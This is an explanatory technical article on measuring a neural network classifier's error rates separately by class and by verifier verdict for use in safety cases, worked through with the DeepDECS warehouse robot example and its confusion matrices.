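# Conditional error rates of neural network classifiers in safety cases

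## Classifiers, verifiers and safety cases

A neural network classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. Where a wrong answer could injure someone or break something, engineers often add a verifier, a second check that runs alongside the classifier and accepts or rejects its answer on each input. Conditional error estimation means counting the classifier's mistakes in each class, separately for inputs the verifier accepts and inputs it rejects. These counts can serve as evidence about the safety of the whole system.

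In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) tested DeepDECS, their method for designing the software that controls such systems, on a simulated mobile robot that carries goods across a warehouse. The robot travels from waypoint to waypoint, and another moving machine may cross its path. When the robot detects the other machine, a small network classifies the two as on a collision course or not, using five numbers: the horizontal and vertical distance between them, and the other machine's speed, angle and angular velocity.

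Suppose the network outputs "no collision course" and the verifier checks the same input. If the verifier accepts, the robot can drive on. If it rejects, the robot can wait a few seconds at its waypoint and try again. Waiting is this robot's fallback, which is what a system does when the verifier rejects. A car might instead slow down or rely on its other sensors, and a diagnostic program might refer the case to a doctor. The verifier's decision leaves the network's answer unchanged but affects how far the robot should trust it, and that degree of trust has to be measured.

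### What a classifier outputs, and what accuracy hides

The network's last layer computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. The class with the largest number is the network's answer, and that number is its confidence. For example, if the logits are 1 for "collision course" and 3 for "no collision course", softmax gives 0.12 and 0.88. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey of run-time checks, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) describe softmax as a mere normalisation that often produces overconfident answers, even though its outputs look like probabilities.

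Developers usually sum up a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test inputs it gets right. Accuracy alone cannot support a safety claim, because it counts all mistakes equally. If the robot's network raises a false alarm, the robot loses a few seconds, but if the network misses a real collision course, the robot may hit the other machine. In an example from *DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), mistaking a "Yield" sign for a "Stop" sign causes little trouble, while the opposite mistake may cause a severe accident.

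Average accuracy can hide large differences between classes. In a made-up test set of 1,000 inputs, 100 are real collision courses. A network that always outputs "no collision course" is right on 900 inputs, and so is one that catches all 100 collision courses but raises 100 false alarms. Both are 90% accurate, but only the first is dangerous, because it misses every collision course. Real networks are less extreme, but the one in the robot was right on 91% of the collision courses and 78% of the clear ones, so a single accuracy figure describes neither class.

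### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For the robot, the claim is that it meets Calinescu and colleagues' requirement of a journey without collision with a probability of at least 0.9 (they assume that collisions cause damage and delay, not loss of life). The evidence includes the network's results on a test set. The argument linking this evidence to the claim has to cover how often another machine turns up, how often the network misses a collision course, and what the robot does after each of the network's answers. It also has to justify the assumption that the test inputs resemble the operational design domain, the conditions in which the designers intend the system to work. The argument therefore depends on the rate of missed collision courses, not on overall accuracy.

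For ordinary software, much of the evidence comes from checking the program against a specification. Ferreira and colleagues explain that this doesn't work for neural networks because nobody has written a specification of what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, and no test can cover every possible image. Checks at run time partly make up for this. The tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) presents them as one layer of assurance alongside testing and formal verification.

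### What the different verifiers check

The cheapest verifier compares the network's confidence with a threshold. Raw confidence is a poor basis for this. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a network calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. For one 110-layer image classifier they found an average gap of 16.5 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit z by a single number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

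pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature above 1 pulls the confidences towards an even split. The developer picks T on separate labelled data, by minimising a penalty that grows when the network gives the true class a low probability. On the 110-layer network this cut the average gap to 1.3 points. Temperature scaling never changes which class ranks first, so accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, describe the method as the most popular way of calibrating classifiers and trace its first use to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox.

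After this scaling, the DeepDECS verifier accepts an input if

maxₖ pₖ ≥ 0.8

and rejects it otherwise. With the logits 1 and 3 from above, the confidence at T = 1 is 0.88 and the verifier accepts. At T = 2 the confidence falls to 0.73 and the verifier rejects. When there are only two classes, that shift is all the temperature can do. The verifier accepts whenever the two logits differ by at least T × ln 4 (about 1.39 T), so a new temperature moves the cut-off but never reorders the inputs from less certain to more certain.

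Calibration has two weaknesses that matter for safety. First, Mattei and Loureiro warn that if the calibration set is so small that the network happens to make no mistakes on it, the fitting procedure drives the temperature towards zero and the confidences towards 1. A confidence threshold would then accept nearly every input. They suggest ruling out temperatures below 1. Second, the definition of calibration averages over classes. If two classes turn up equally often at a confidence of 0.8, a network that is right on 95% of one and 65% of the other is still perfectly calibrated at that confidence.

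The second verifier in DeepDECS sets confidence aside and tests whether a small change of the input could change the answer. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ ε

The double bars stand for the L2 norm, which is ordinary straight-line distance. Calinescu and colleagues set the radius ε to 0.05. Three of the robot's five inputs run from −1 to 1, so the radius is a fortieth of their range.

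Nobody can try infinitely many values of x′ while a robot waits. DeepDECS therefore uses a construction called a GloRo Net, from Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, which adds one extra "reject" output to the network. For each class i, the method computes in advance a number Kᵢ that limits how much the logit of that class can change per unit of change in the input (an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant). Let j be the class on top. Within the distance ε, its logit can fall by at most Kⱼε, and the logit of a rival i can rise by at most Kᵢε. So the verifier accepts only if

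zⱼ > zᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ) ε for every rival i

With logits of 3 and 1 and both bounds equal to 10, the right-hand side is 1 + 20 × 0.05 = 2, and the verifier accepts. With both bounds equal to 25, it is 3.5, and the verifier rejects. Each bound is the product of one stretch factor per layer and can be larger than the network's true rate of change. The verifier may therefore reject an input at which the network is robust, but it never accepts one at which the network is not robust.

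Leino and colleagues prove mathematically that the network's answer stays the same for nearby inputs, but not that the answer is right. A network that wrongly outputs "no collision course" across a whole region of dangerous inputs is robust in the middle of that region. Near a true boundary, robustness can even guarantee a mistake. If a slight change of heading separates a hit from a miss, a network that gives the same answer on both sides must be wrong on one of them.

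Such proofs also cover only small regions around individual inputs, as Grese and Pasareanu note in *Verification of the learned model*, guidance published by the University of York. To get larger regions, they describe grouping the data into clusters that share a label, then proving that the network gives a single label within some radius of each cluster's centre. They suggest that a system could use these "safe regions" as guards at run time by checking whether a new input falls inside one.

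Other verifiers apply rules to the values of neurons inside the network. In many networks a neuron is either off (zero) or on, so a developer can record the on-off patterns that the training data produce in one layer and reject any later input that produces a new pattern. Ferreira and colleagues found no agreement on which layer to watch. For detectors that work on laser scans, *TRIM* (2026) points to evidence that early layers are more informative than the last ones. These rules are also awkward in a safety case because, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) explains, a condition on neuron values is opaque from the point of view of system safety. For example, a reviewer cannot tell which hazard corresponds to a particular neuron being off.

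An out-of-distribution detector checks whether an input resembles the training data. One common design uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it, and rejects inputs that it rebuilds badly. In the robot's simulations the other machine never moved faster than 2 units per second, so a good detector should reject a case where it moves at 4. The classifier might still get that case right and get a familiar one wrong, so Dario and colleagues treat unfamiliarity as a rough proxy for error at best. They distinguish this check from two others a monitor can make: whether the system is inside its operational design domain, and whether the model is likely to fail on the specific input. A conditional error rate measures how often the model fails, whichever of these checks produced the verdict.

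The last kind of verifier is a second, smaller network. In DeepDyve, Li and colleagues run both networks on every input and accept the answer if the two agree. If they disagree, the system reruns the large network and accepts its new answer. This fallback suits the faults that DeepDyve targets, such as bits flipped in memory by stray radiation or an attack, because the same fault rarely recurs on the second run. It does not correct ordinary misclassifications, because the large network makes the same mistake when rerun on the same input. An engineer could keep the comparison and replace the fallback with waiting or braking. But the reduction in risk that Li and colleagues report, up to 90% at around 10% extra computation, is for hardware faults and does not carry over to misclassifications.

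### "Verified" does not mean "proved correct"

Papers in this field often call an accepted input "verified", meaning only that it passed a check. The word can be misread, because formal verification in software engineering ends in a proof that a program meets its specification. Calinescu and colleagues define acceptance as a judgement that the network is "likely" to classify the input correctly. Both of their verifiers rely on an intuition that passing the check indicates a correct answer, which they then test on data.

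Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, call a decision safe if the class stays the same under small manipulations of the image. They distinguish this from risk, the probability of misclassification, which is what a safety case needs. Their definition also assumes that all images in the neighbourhood look alike to a person and so share one true class. That assumption is reasonable for a photograph of a car taken through a scratched lens, but much less obvious for five numbers that describe a near miss.

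### Origins

In pattern recognition, letting a classifier decline to answer is called the reject option. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, set out the decision theory for it in 1957 and analysed the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1970. Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of t. Accepting an answer that is right with probability p then has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the best rule is to reject whenever p is below 1 − t. A threshold of 0.8 therefore suits a system in which a rejection is a fifth as bad as an error and all errors are equally bad. The robot does not fit that description. If hitting the other machine were fifty times as bad as waiting, the robot should accept "no collision course" only at a probability of 0.98 or more.

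Machine learning researchers now call this selective classification, and some recent networks learn to classify and to reject in a single training process. Ferreira and colleagues see a practical drawback in this approach because any change to the rejection rule means retraining the whole model.

Engineers of dependable computers developed a similar arrangement, in which a simple component checks a complex one, under names such as "safety bag" and "safety kernel". In the Simplex architecture, which *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) traces to Seto and colleagues and to Sha, a monitor switches from an advanced controller to a simple baseline controller when safety requires it. DeepDyve uses an idea from processor design, where a small core checks the results of a faster, more complicated one.

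Classical checkers could use an independent measurement, which most verifiers of neural networks lack. Ferreira and colleagues describe a factory robot that must not hit a person. Its monitor compares the braking distance with the laser-measured distance to the nearest obstacle, whatever that obstacle is. There is usually no such measurement for a network that has to tell pedestrians from vehicles in a camera image. The verifier has to work from the same image or from the network's internal values, and it will accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones.

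## Measuring errors by class and by verdict

An engineer can measure how often a verifier accepts a network's wrong answers by counting these cases in test data. The procedure below follows the first stage of DeepDECS and treats the network and the verifier as black boxes.

1. Set aside labelled inputs that played no part in training the network, fitting its temperature or choosing the verifier's threshold.
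2. Run the network and the verifier on every one of these inputs, with the settings they will have in operation. Record the true class, the network's answer and the verifier's verdict.
3. Split the records by verdict.
4. For each verdict, fill in a confusion matrix, a table with one row per true class and one column per answer. Each cell holds the number of inputs with that true class and that answer.
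5. Divide each count by a total. The choice of total decides which question the resulting rate answers.

The separation in step 1 matters because tuning favours settings that did well by chance. If a developer tries fifty thresholds on the same data and keeps the one with the fewest accepted mistakes, part of that threshold's good result is chance and will not repeat in operation. Calinescu and colleagues' second case study is a network that classifies a driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. They used 60% of the data for training, 15% for calibration and validation, and 25% for testing. For the warehouse robot, they mention only an 80% training share and a 20% test share, so it is unclear which data they used to fit the temperature. Fitting a single number on thousands of inputs probably does little harm, but a safety case should document which data was used.

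Calinescu and colleagues say a key limitation of the method is that it relies on a representative test set. They give the example of an outdoor vision system trained in summer that then has to work in snow. Their robot data come from a simulator that gives the other machine a random position, heading and speed, so the measured rates apply to random encounters in open space. In a warehouse with aisles, most machines would approach from a few directions, and the rates could be better or worse.

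### More than one verifier

Two verifiers can return four combinations of verdicts, and n verifiers can return 2ⁿ. Each combination gets its own confusion matrix, so with no verifiers there is a single ordinary one. Calinescu and colleagues compare this to a doctor who asks herself whether the symptoms are familiar and whether she is well rested. If she knows from past cases how often she was right under each of the four pairs of answers, she knows when to ask a colleague.

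The number of cells grows quickly. The driver network has three classes, so each of its matrices has nine cells. With two verifiers there are 36 cells, 24 of them for mistakes. All the cells are filled from the same test set, so each added verifier leaves fewer examples per cell on average.

Some combinations of check results may never occur. In *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2022), an earlier preprint of the robot study, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues report that no test input passed the confidence check but failed the local robustness check. That left three groups: inputs that passed both checks, inputs that passed only the robustness check, and inputs that failed both.

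Merging such groups by the number of checks passed can hide cases where inputs that passed more checks have a higher error rate. The published paper claims higher accuracy for inputs that more verifiers accept, and that is true of the robot's inputs as a whole. But the preprint's chart of error rates implies that the network missed about 7% of the collision courses that passed both checks and only about 4% of those that passed the robustness check alone. An engineer who cares most about missed collision courses would want to see those two figures separately.

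The procedure does not require the verifier to be accurate. If a verifier accepts inputs at random, its accepted and rejected matrices will show the same error rates, apart from chance variation, and the designer can ignore it. If a verifier is reliably wrong, the rejected inputs will have the lower error rates, and the designer can trust the classifier on those instead. Calinescu and colleagues compare such a verifier to a weather service that forecasts dry weather on rainy days, whose regular users learn to take an umbrella when the forecast is dry.

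### The robot's counts

Calinescu and colleagues print both matrices for the robot that uses only the confidence check. Class 1 is "on collision course" and class 2 is "not on collision course", or "clear" for short. The test set has 49,000 inputs.

| Verdict | True class | Answer "collision course" | Answer "clear" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Collision course | 2,302 | 180 | 2,482 |
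| Accepted | Clear | 1,266 | 25,095 | 26,361 |
| Rejected | Collision course | 2,786 | 353 | 3,139 |
| Rejected | Clear | 8,447 | 8,571 | 17,018 |

The counts come from the paper. Unless otherwise noted, the percentages below are calculated from these counts and do not appear in the paper.

The verifier accepts 28,843 inputs, or 58.9%. The network is right on 95.0% of the accepted inputs and 56.3% of the rejected ones, so the verdict helps predict whether the network is right. But 91% of the accepted inputs belong to the clear class, so the 95.0% is weak evidence of the network's accuracy on collision courses.

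### Three rates from one count

The most dangerous cell holds the 180 inputs for which the other machine was on a collision course, the network answered "clear" and the verifier accepted that answer. A robot that acts on accepted answers would have kept driving in each case. Whether 180 is a lot depends on which total it is divided by.

Let Cᵥ[k, k′] be the number of test inputs with verdict v, true class k and answer k′. The joint error rate divides this count by n(k), the number of test inputs of class k under any verdict:

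joint rate = Cᵥ[k, k′] / n(k) = P(answer k′ and verdict v, given class k)

The test set has 2,482 + 3,139 = 5,621 collision courses. The classifier gave an accepted "clear" on 180 of them, so the joint rate of "accepted and missed" on collision courses is 180 / 5,621 = 3.2%. A model of the whole system needs this rate because such a model starts from the state of the world and works forward to what the robot perceives.

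The conditional error rate divides the same count by nᵥ(k), the number of test inputs of class k that received verdict v:

conditional rate = Cᵥ[k, k′] / nᵥ(k) = P(answer k′, given class k and verdict v)

The network missed 180 of the 2,482 collision courses that the verifier accepted, or 7.3%. An engineer can use this rate to judge how reliable the network is on accepted collision courses, and can compare it fairly with the rate on those the verifier stopped, where the network missed 353 of 3,139, or 11.2%.

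The robot itself can use neither of these rates directly, because it never sees the true class. It sees an answer and a verdict. The predictive error rate therefore divides by mᵥ(k′), the number of test inputs that received answer k′ and verdict v:

predictive rate = Cᵥ[k, k′] / mᵥ(k′) = P(class k, given answer k′ and verdict v)

The network gave an accepted "clear" 180 + 25,095 = 25,275 times, so the predictive rate is 180 / 25,275 = 0.71%. With more than two classes, the chance that an answer k′ is wrong is the sum of this rate over every true class k other than k′.

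The same 180 inputs give a rate of 7.3%, 3.2% or 0.71%, depending on the denominator. A safety case has to state which denominator it uses, because an author could truthfully call any of these "the rate of missed collisions among verified inputs".

The joint and conditional rates differ by one factor, the acceptance rate of the class:

joint rate of an accepted error = acceptance rate × conditional rate

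The verifier accepts 44.2% of the collision courses, and 44.2% of 7.3% is 3.2%. It accepts 60.8% of the clear inputs. The table gives the results for both kinds of mistake.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all collision courses | 44.2% | 55.8% | 100% |
| Share of all clear inputs | 60.8% | 39.2% | 100% |
| Missed collision courses, conditional rate | 7.3% | 11.2% | 9.5% |
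| Missed collision courses, joint rate | 3.2% | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| False alarms, conditional rate | 4.8% | 49.6% | 22.4% |
| False alarms, joint rate | 2.9% | 19.5% | 22.4% |

The false alarm rate is ten times higher among rejected inputs than among accepted ones, but the rate of missed collision courses is only modestly higher. Calinescu and colleagues illustrate the network's greater accuracy on accepted inputs with the figures for clear inputs, which are 95% when accepted and 50% when rejected. For collision courses, the figures are 93% and 89%.

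Yet the joint rate has fallen. A robot that drove on after every "clear" would do so on 9.5% of collision courses. If it drives on only after an accepted "clear", that falls to 3.2% at the first look. Most of this improvement comes from rejecting more than half of the collision courses, not from the verifier's skill at spotting wrong answers. A verifier that rejected 55.8% of collision courses at random would already lower the rate to 4.2% (44.2% of 9.5%), so skill accounts for only the last percentage point. The drawback is that the verifier also rejects 39.2% of the clear inputs.

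For the same reason, a conditional rate alone can mislead an engineer. Under a stricter threshold, the verifier might accept only 1,000 of the 5,621 collision courses, with the network missing 90 of those. The conditional rate would rise from 7.3% to 9%, but the joint rate would halve to 1.6%, so the robot would receive an accepted "clear" on half as many collision courses. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on what happens after a rejection, since a robot that waits will look again and may get an accepted wrong answer the second time.

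### How class frequency changes the predictive rate

The joint and conditional rates are both calculated for a given true class. If the test set had twice as many collision courses of the same kinds, all the counts in those rows would roughly double and the rates would stay the same. The predictive rate compares a count from one row with a count from another, so it changes whenever the balance between the classes changes.

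Collision courses make up 11.5% of the robot's test set. In the system model, however, Calinescu and colleagues assume that once the robot has detected another machine, the two are on a collision course with a probability of 0.25, which they describe as known from historical data.

Out of 1,000 encounters at the model's share, 250 are collision courses and 750 are clear. The robot receives an accepted "clear" on 8 of the collision courses (3.2%) and 434 of the clear encounters (57.9%). So 8 of the 442 accepted "clear" answers are wrong, or 1.8%. With the same network and verifier, the figure was 0.71% at the test set's own share.

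In general, if π(k) is the share of class k in operation and J(k) is the joint rate at which class k receives the answer and verdict in question, Bayes' rule gives

P(class k, given answer and verdict) = π(k) J(k) / Σⱼ π(j) J(j)

where the sum runs over all classes, including the one for which the answer is correct. The next table applies this to the robot's four combinations of answer and verdict. The last column assumes equal shares, which developers often create on purpose so that a network sees enough of the rarer class in training.

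| Answer and verdict | Chance of being wrong at 11.5% collision courses | At 25% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear", accepted | 0.71% | 1.8% | 5.2% |
| "Clear", rejected | 4.0% | 9.6% | 24.1% |
| "Collision course", accepted | 35.5% | 17.6% | 6.7% |
| "Collision course", rejected | 75.2% | 54.1% | 28.2% |

Such shifts can decide whether the robot may act. If a collision is fifty times as bad as a wait, the 0.98 threshold from earlier allows at most a 2% chance of a collision course. An accepted "clear" meets that limit when collision courses make up 11.5% of inputs and just meets it at 25%, but no longer does at about 27%. A busier warehouse could therefore undermine the safety argument even if the network's behaviour on each class stayed the same. The table also shows that, at the test set's share, more than a third of accepted warnings are wrong even though the verifier approved them,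 because clear inputs are so much more common.

The formula calls for joint rates, but it is easy to put in conditional rates by mistake. With 7.3% for the accepted collision courses and 95.2% for the accepted clear inputs, a share of 25% then gives 2.5% instead of 1.8%. The error arises because the calculation assumes that the verifier accepts both classes equally often. Conditional rates do work when combined with the class shares among accepted inputs, but those shares depend on the verifier and have to come from the acceptance rates.

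A test set can have the wrong class balance and still yield usable joint and conditional rates. An engineer can collect as many collision courses as needed, even if they are rare in the warehouse, and correct for their frequency afterwards. This only works if the inputs within each class are typical of that class. Suppose the network misses 2% of head-on collision courses and 20% of those from the side. The miss rate for the whole class is then 7.4% if 70% of the cases are head-on, and 14.6% if 30% are. Correcting for class frequency cannot remove this difference, because it comes from the mix of cases within the class.

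### Discrepancies in the published example

The robot example is useful because it includes raw counts, but the paper contradicts itself in several places, which matters to anyone using its numbers.

The most consequential contradiction in Calinescu and colleagues is that the formula defines joint rates, while the worked example computes conditional rates. The formula divides each count by the number of inputs of that class under all verdicts, and Calinescu and colleagues require the rates of each class to sum to 1 over all answers and verdicts. The worked example instead divides by the number of inputs of that class with the given verdict. For class 1, it gives 0.93 and 0.07 for accepted inputs and 0.89 and 0.11 for rejected ones, which sum to 2. The formula would have given 0.41, 0.03, 0.50 and 0.06. For class 2, the example gives 0.05, 0.95, 0.50 and 0.50, while the formula would have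 given 0.03, 0.58, 0.19 and 0.20.

A reader who took the printed 0.07 for a joint rate would more than double the estimated chance of an accepted miss. The authors' own system model probably does not contain this error. The model multiplies the share of each class by the rates to get the probabilities of eight outcomes, one for each combination of true class, answer and verdict. These probabilities must sum to 1, as they do with joint rates, but with the printed rates they would sum to 2. According to the preprint, the software that builds the model also takes the raw confusion matrices as its input, so nobody has to type in the rates by hand. This is an inference from how the model and the tool work, and checking the model files would settle the matter. Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues say on the project's web page, *DeepDECS*, that the files are freely available, along with the networks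 and the datasets.

The paper also has a smaller error, a misprint in the calculation of the miss rate for accepted inputs. It shows 242 / 2,482, but the matrix has 180 instead of 242. The matrix must be right, since 2,302 + 180 = 2,482 and 180 / 2,482 rounds to the printed 0.07. Using 242 would give 0.10.

The paper's class labels are also inconsistent. Class 1 means "on collision course" in the worked example, but collision courses have the label 2 in the description of the simulator data, and class 1 is "not on collision course" in the main text of the preprint. Under the swapped labels, the network would miss 49.6% of the rejected collision courses and 22.4% of all collision courses. The paper reports accuracies of 91% for collision courses and 78% for clear inputs. The counts give 90.5% for class 1 and 77.6% for class 2, so class 1 has to be the collision courses.

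The size of the test set is harder to determine. The worked example has 49,000 inputs, and according to a footnote, its numbers are actual values from the evaluation. But the evaluation section describes 10,000 collision and 10,000 no-collision data points, 20% of which formed the test set, which would be 4,000 inputs. The preprint has 6,000 of each kind, which would make a test set of 2,400, yet it reports the same eight rates to two decimal places. Perhaps the authors ran the simulator again to produce a larger test set and left the old description in place, though nothing in either version confirms this. The 11.5% share of collision courses would fit this explanation, since machines with random positions and headings should miss each other more often than not, whereas equal numbers suggest deliberate balancing.

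If the smaller set were the true source and had equal classes, it would contain about 2,000 collision courses. At the measured rates, the verifier would accept about 880 of them, and the network would miss about 64 of those. The conditional rate would still be 7.3%, but it would come from about a third as many observed misses and have a wider margin of error. In that test set, the chance that an accepted "clear" was actually a collision course would be 5.2%, seven times the figure from the printed counts.

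## The case for putting measured rates into a system model

How often a robot crashes depends on its surroundings and its fallback, as well as on how often its network misses a collision course. Calinescu and colleagues combine all of these in a mathematical model of the whole system. They enter the measured rates as fixed numbers and use a program to calculate the probability of a collision.

To prove that a system is safe, engineers normally model every component. This is hard when the model must include a camera, the light and weather, and a network with perhaps millions of parameters. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, point out that proofs about complete systems exist for sensors that deliver a few numbers but become intractable for cameras. They therefore replace the camera and the network with a table of measured probabilities,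 which gives the probability of each network answer for each true state of the world. The controller and the physics stay in the model.

The size of the table of measured error rates depends on the number of classes, so a network with a billion parameters adds no more to the model than one with a hundred. The engineer needs only a labelled test set, and most developers compute a confusion matrix anyway. If the network is retrained, the engineer fills in a new table and reruns the calculation. The result is a probability of collision rather than misclassification, so it is in the same terms as the safety requirement.

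*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) compares putting measured rates into a system model with two other approaches. One is to verify the network together with a model of the sensor, which works only for networks of modest size. The other is to write a contract, a condition on the network's outputs that would be enough to keep the system safe. Real networks sometimes break the contract, and this approach then gives no measure of how safe the system still is.

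Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray took a similar approach in 2021, using confusion matrices to analyse systems against requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, such as "no collision occurs before the journey ends". Calinescu and colleagues note that this analysis takes the controller as given. DeepDECS instead uses the measured rates to choose the controller.

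### From perfect to imperfect perception

DeepDECS models the system as a discrete-time Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. The engineer first writes a chain in which perception is perfect. Calinescu and colleagues estimate that someone familiar with such models needs a few hours for a small or medium-sized system. For the robot, the chain describes what happens at one waypoint:

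1. The robot looks for another machine. It finds one with a probability of 0.8, and otherwise it drives on.
2. If there is another machine, the two are on a collision course with a probability of 0.25.
3. The controller decides whether to drive or wait.
4. If the robot waits, five seconds pass and it starts again at step 1, with a fresh draw of both probabilities. If it drives, it reaches the next waypoint after 9.95 seconds, or 2.57 seconds later if it was on a collision course.

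In this first chain, the controller knows the true class when it decides. A software tool then adds the network and the verifier. Each state gets two more entries, the network's answer and the verifier's verdict, and the tool changes the step in which the robot observes its surroundings. Where the first chain moved to true class k with some probability, the new chain multiplies this by the joint rate:

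P(class k, answer k′, verdict v) = P(class k) × joint rate of k′ and v for class k

The true class stays in the model because it determines whether the robot collides, but the controller now bases its decision only on the answer, the verdict and the information it has about the robot itself. The first of the paper's four theorems confirms that the resulting model is a valid Markov chain and that the controller's choices are independent of the true class.

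With one verifier, the robot's controller consists of four probabilities of waiting, one each for an accepted "clear", a rejected "clear", an accepted "collision course" and a rejected "collision course". Calinescu and colleagues try every combination of values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 11⁴ = 14,641 controllers. For each one, the probabilistic model checker PRISM calculates the chance of a journey without collision and the expected travel time. It calculates both directly from the chain instead of estimating them from simulated runs.

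The search discards every controller that breaks a constraint, here the minimum probability of 0.9. It keeps the remaining controllers that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that none of the others is better on one objective without being worse on another. The designer then picks from this set, which might range from a controller that makes the robot slow and cautious to one that makes it fast but only just meets the constraint.

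The printed listing of the robot model appears to contain a mistake. It marks a collision whenever the robot drives on while the variable for the environment is "on collision course", which is also the variable's starting value. The robot has a 0.2 probability of finding no other machine at its first look, and it would then count as having collided, so no controller could reach 0.9. Calinescu and colleagues report controllers that reach it, so the model they ran probably differs from the listing. A model checker calculates correctly from whatever model it is given, so a safety case that relies on one has to justify the model as well as the rates.

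### A calculation for the robot

The verifier's effect on the whole system is easy to work out for simple controllers. The following simplified calculation is not from the paper. It uses the joint rates from the robot's test set, considers a single waypoint and counts a collision whenever the robot drives on while another machine is on a collision course with it.

Suppose a robot drives only on an accepted "clear", or when no other machine is present. Each look has three possible outcomes.

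- It drives into a collision course with probability 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.032 = 0.006.
- It drives on safely with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.579 = 0.547.
- Otherwise it waits and looks again.

The robot has a probability of 0.006 + 0.547 = 0.553 of driving at each look. Since the looks are independent, it takes 1 / 0.553 = 1.8 looks on average before it drives, and the chance that it ends in a collision is 0.0064 / 0.553 = 1.2%. The table compares this with three other robots.

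| The robot drives | Chance of collision | Average looks | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 20% | 1.0 | 10.5 s |
| On every "clear" | 2.8% | 1.5 | 12.3 s |
| Only on an accepted "clear" | 1.2% | 1.8 | 14.0 s |
| Whenever the way really is clear | 0% | 1.3 | 11.2 s |

Waiting for acceptance more than halves the collisions and adds 1.7 seconds. Any extra waiting would achieve part of that reduction, because a robot that waits long enough will eventually find no other machine around. A robot without a verifier could also reduce collisions to 1.2% by ignoring most "clear" answers at random, but it would need 3.5 looks on average instead of 1.8, so the verifier's contribution is the time it saves at the same level of risk.

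In the model, which covers one waypoint, all three robots that take account of a collision course meet the requirement of 0.9, even the one without a verifier. But the requirement applies to the whole journey. If the waypoints are independent, the robot that drives on every "clear" stays above 0.9 for up to three waypoints, and the robot that waits for acceptance does so for up to nine.

A search that also minimises travel time may use up whatever risk the constraint allows. One controller on the grid drives on after every "clear" and after six out of ten rejected warnings of a collision course. By the same calculation, it collides in 9.6% of cases and takes 11.3 seconds, so it meets the constraint at a single waypoint. Such warnings are often wrong, so ignoring some of them saves time. An engineer may still be reluctant to defend a robot that drives on after a warning, and would have to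 set a stricter constraint to rule out this controller.

### The two DeepDECS studies

Calinescu and colleagues tested the method on the warehouse robot and on a system that keeps drivers attentive in cars that drive themselves but may ask them to take over. Sensors record the driver's eye movements, heart rate and skin response, along with data from the car, and the network classifies the driver's attentiveness into one of three levels. The controller then chooses any combination of visual, acoustic and haptic alerts.

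| | Warehouse robot | Driver attentiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | 2 | 3 |
| Source of the data | Simulated encounters | People in a driving simulator |
| Constraints | No collision with probability of at least 0.9 | Expected risk of at most 100 and nuisance of at most 6,000 over 45 minutes |
| Objectives | Fewer collisions, shorter journey | Lower risk, less nuisance |
| Search | All values on a grid, under an hour on a laptop | Genetic algorithm, five hours on five processors |

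In the driver study, risk and nuisance are scores that the modeller assigns to the states of the chain and adds up over the trip. A risk of 100 is therefore not a frequency of accidents, and a safety case would need a further argument to connect the two.

Both studies compared four setups: no verifier, the confidence check, the local robustness check, and both checks together. They also included a controller with perfect perception as the upper limit. In both, using no verifier gave the worst trade-offs and using both verifiers gave the best. For the robot, the robustness check alone did slightly better than the confidence check. For the drivers, the confidence check did much better, and adding the robustness check made almost no difference. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that further verifiers bring diminishing returns.

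Calinescu and colleagues also designed controllers on the assumption that the network is always right, which is all a designer can do without measured rates. In both studies, these controllers' actual results differed from the expected ones. Only two of the expected trade-offs met the constraint for the robot, and none did for the drivers. The robot's expected results were too pessimistic, which they attribute to the network's lower accuracy on clear inputs. False alarms make the warehouse look more dangerous than it is. At the measured rates, the network classifies 39% of encounters as "collision course", although only 25% are.

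This comparison supports measuring the rates, but isolating the benefit of a verifier would require a baseline with measured rates and no verifier. The model checker also calculated the results from the same rates that guided the search, so the studies show which controller is best if the rates are right, but not whether the rates would hold on new data.

The verifier has to finish before the controller acts. On an ordinary laptop, the mean time per input ranged from 0.2 milliseconds for the confidence check alone to 110.2 milliseconds for both checks in the driver study. Calinescu and colleagues compare the longer time with the 30 seconds that a United Nations regulation gives a car to establish that its driver is unavailable, which is over 270 times as long. The same delay would matter more in a system that has to react within a tenth of a second.

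### Why an added verifier never hurts in theory

The other three theorems in the paper follow from one observation. A controller that sees only answers and verdicts still behaves in a definite way in each true class:

P(drive, given class k) = Σ (joint rate of k′ and v for class k) × P(drive, given k′ and v)

where the sum runs over all answers k′ and verdicts v. A robot that drives only on an accepted "clear" drives into 3.2% of collision courses and past 57.9% of clear encounters. A robot with perfect perception could do exactly the same by drawing lots, if it chose to drive into 3.2% of the collision courses it recognised. The model checker would find the same collision probability and the same travel time for both.

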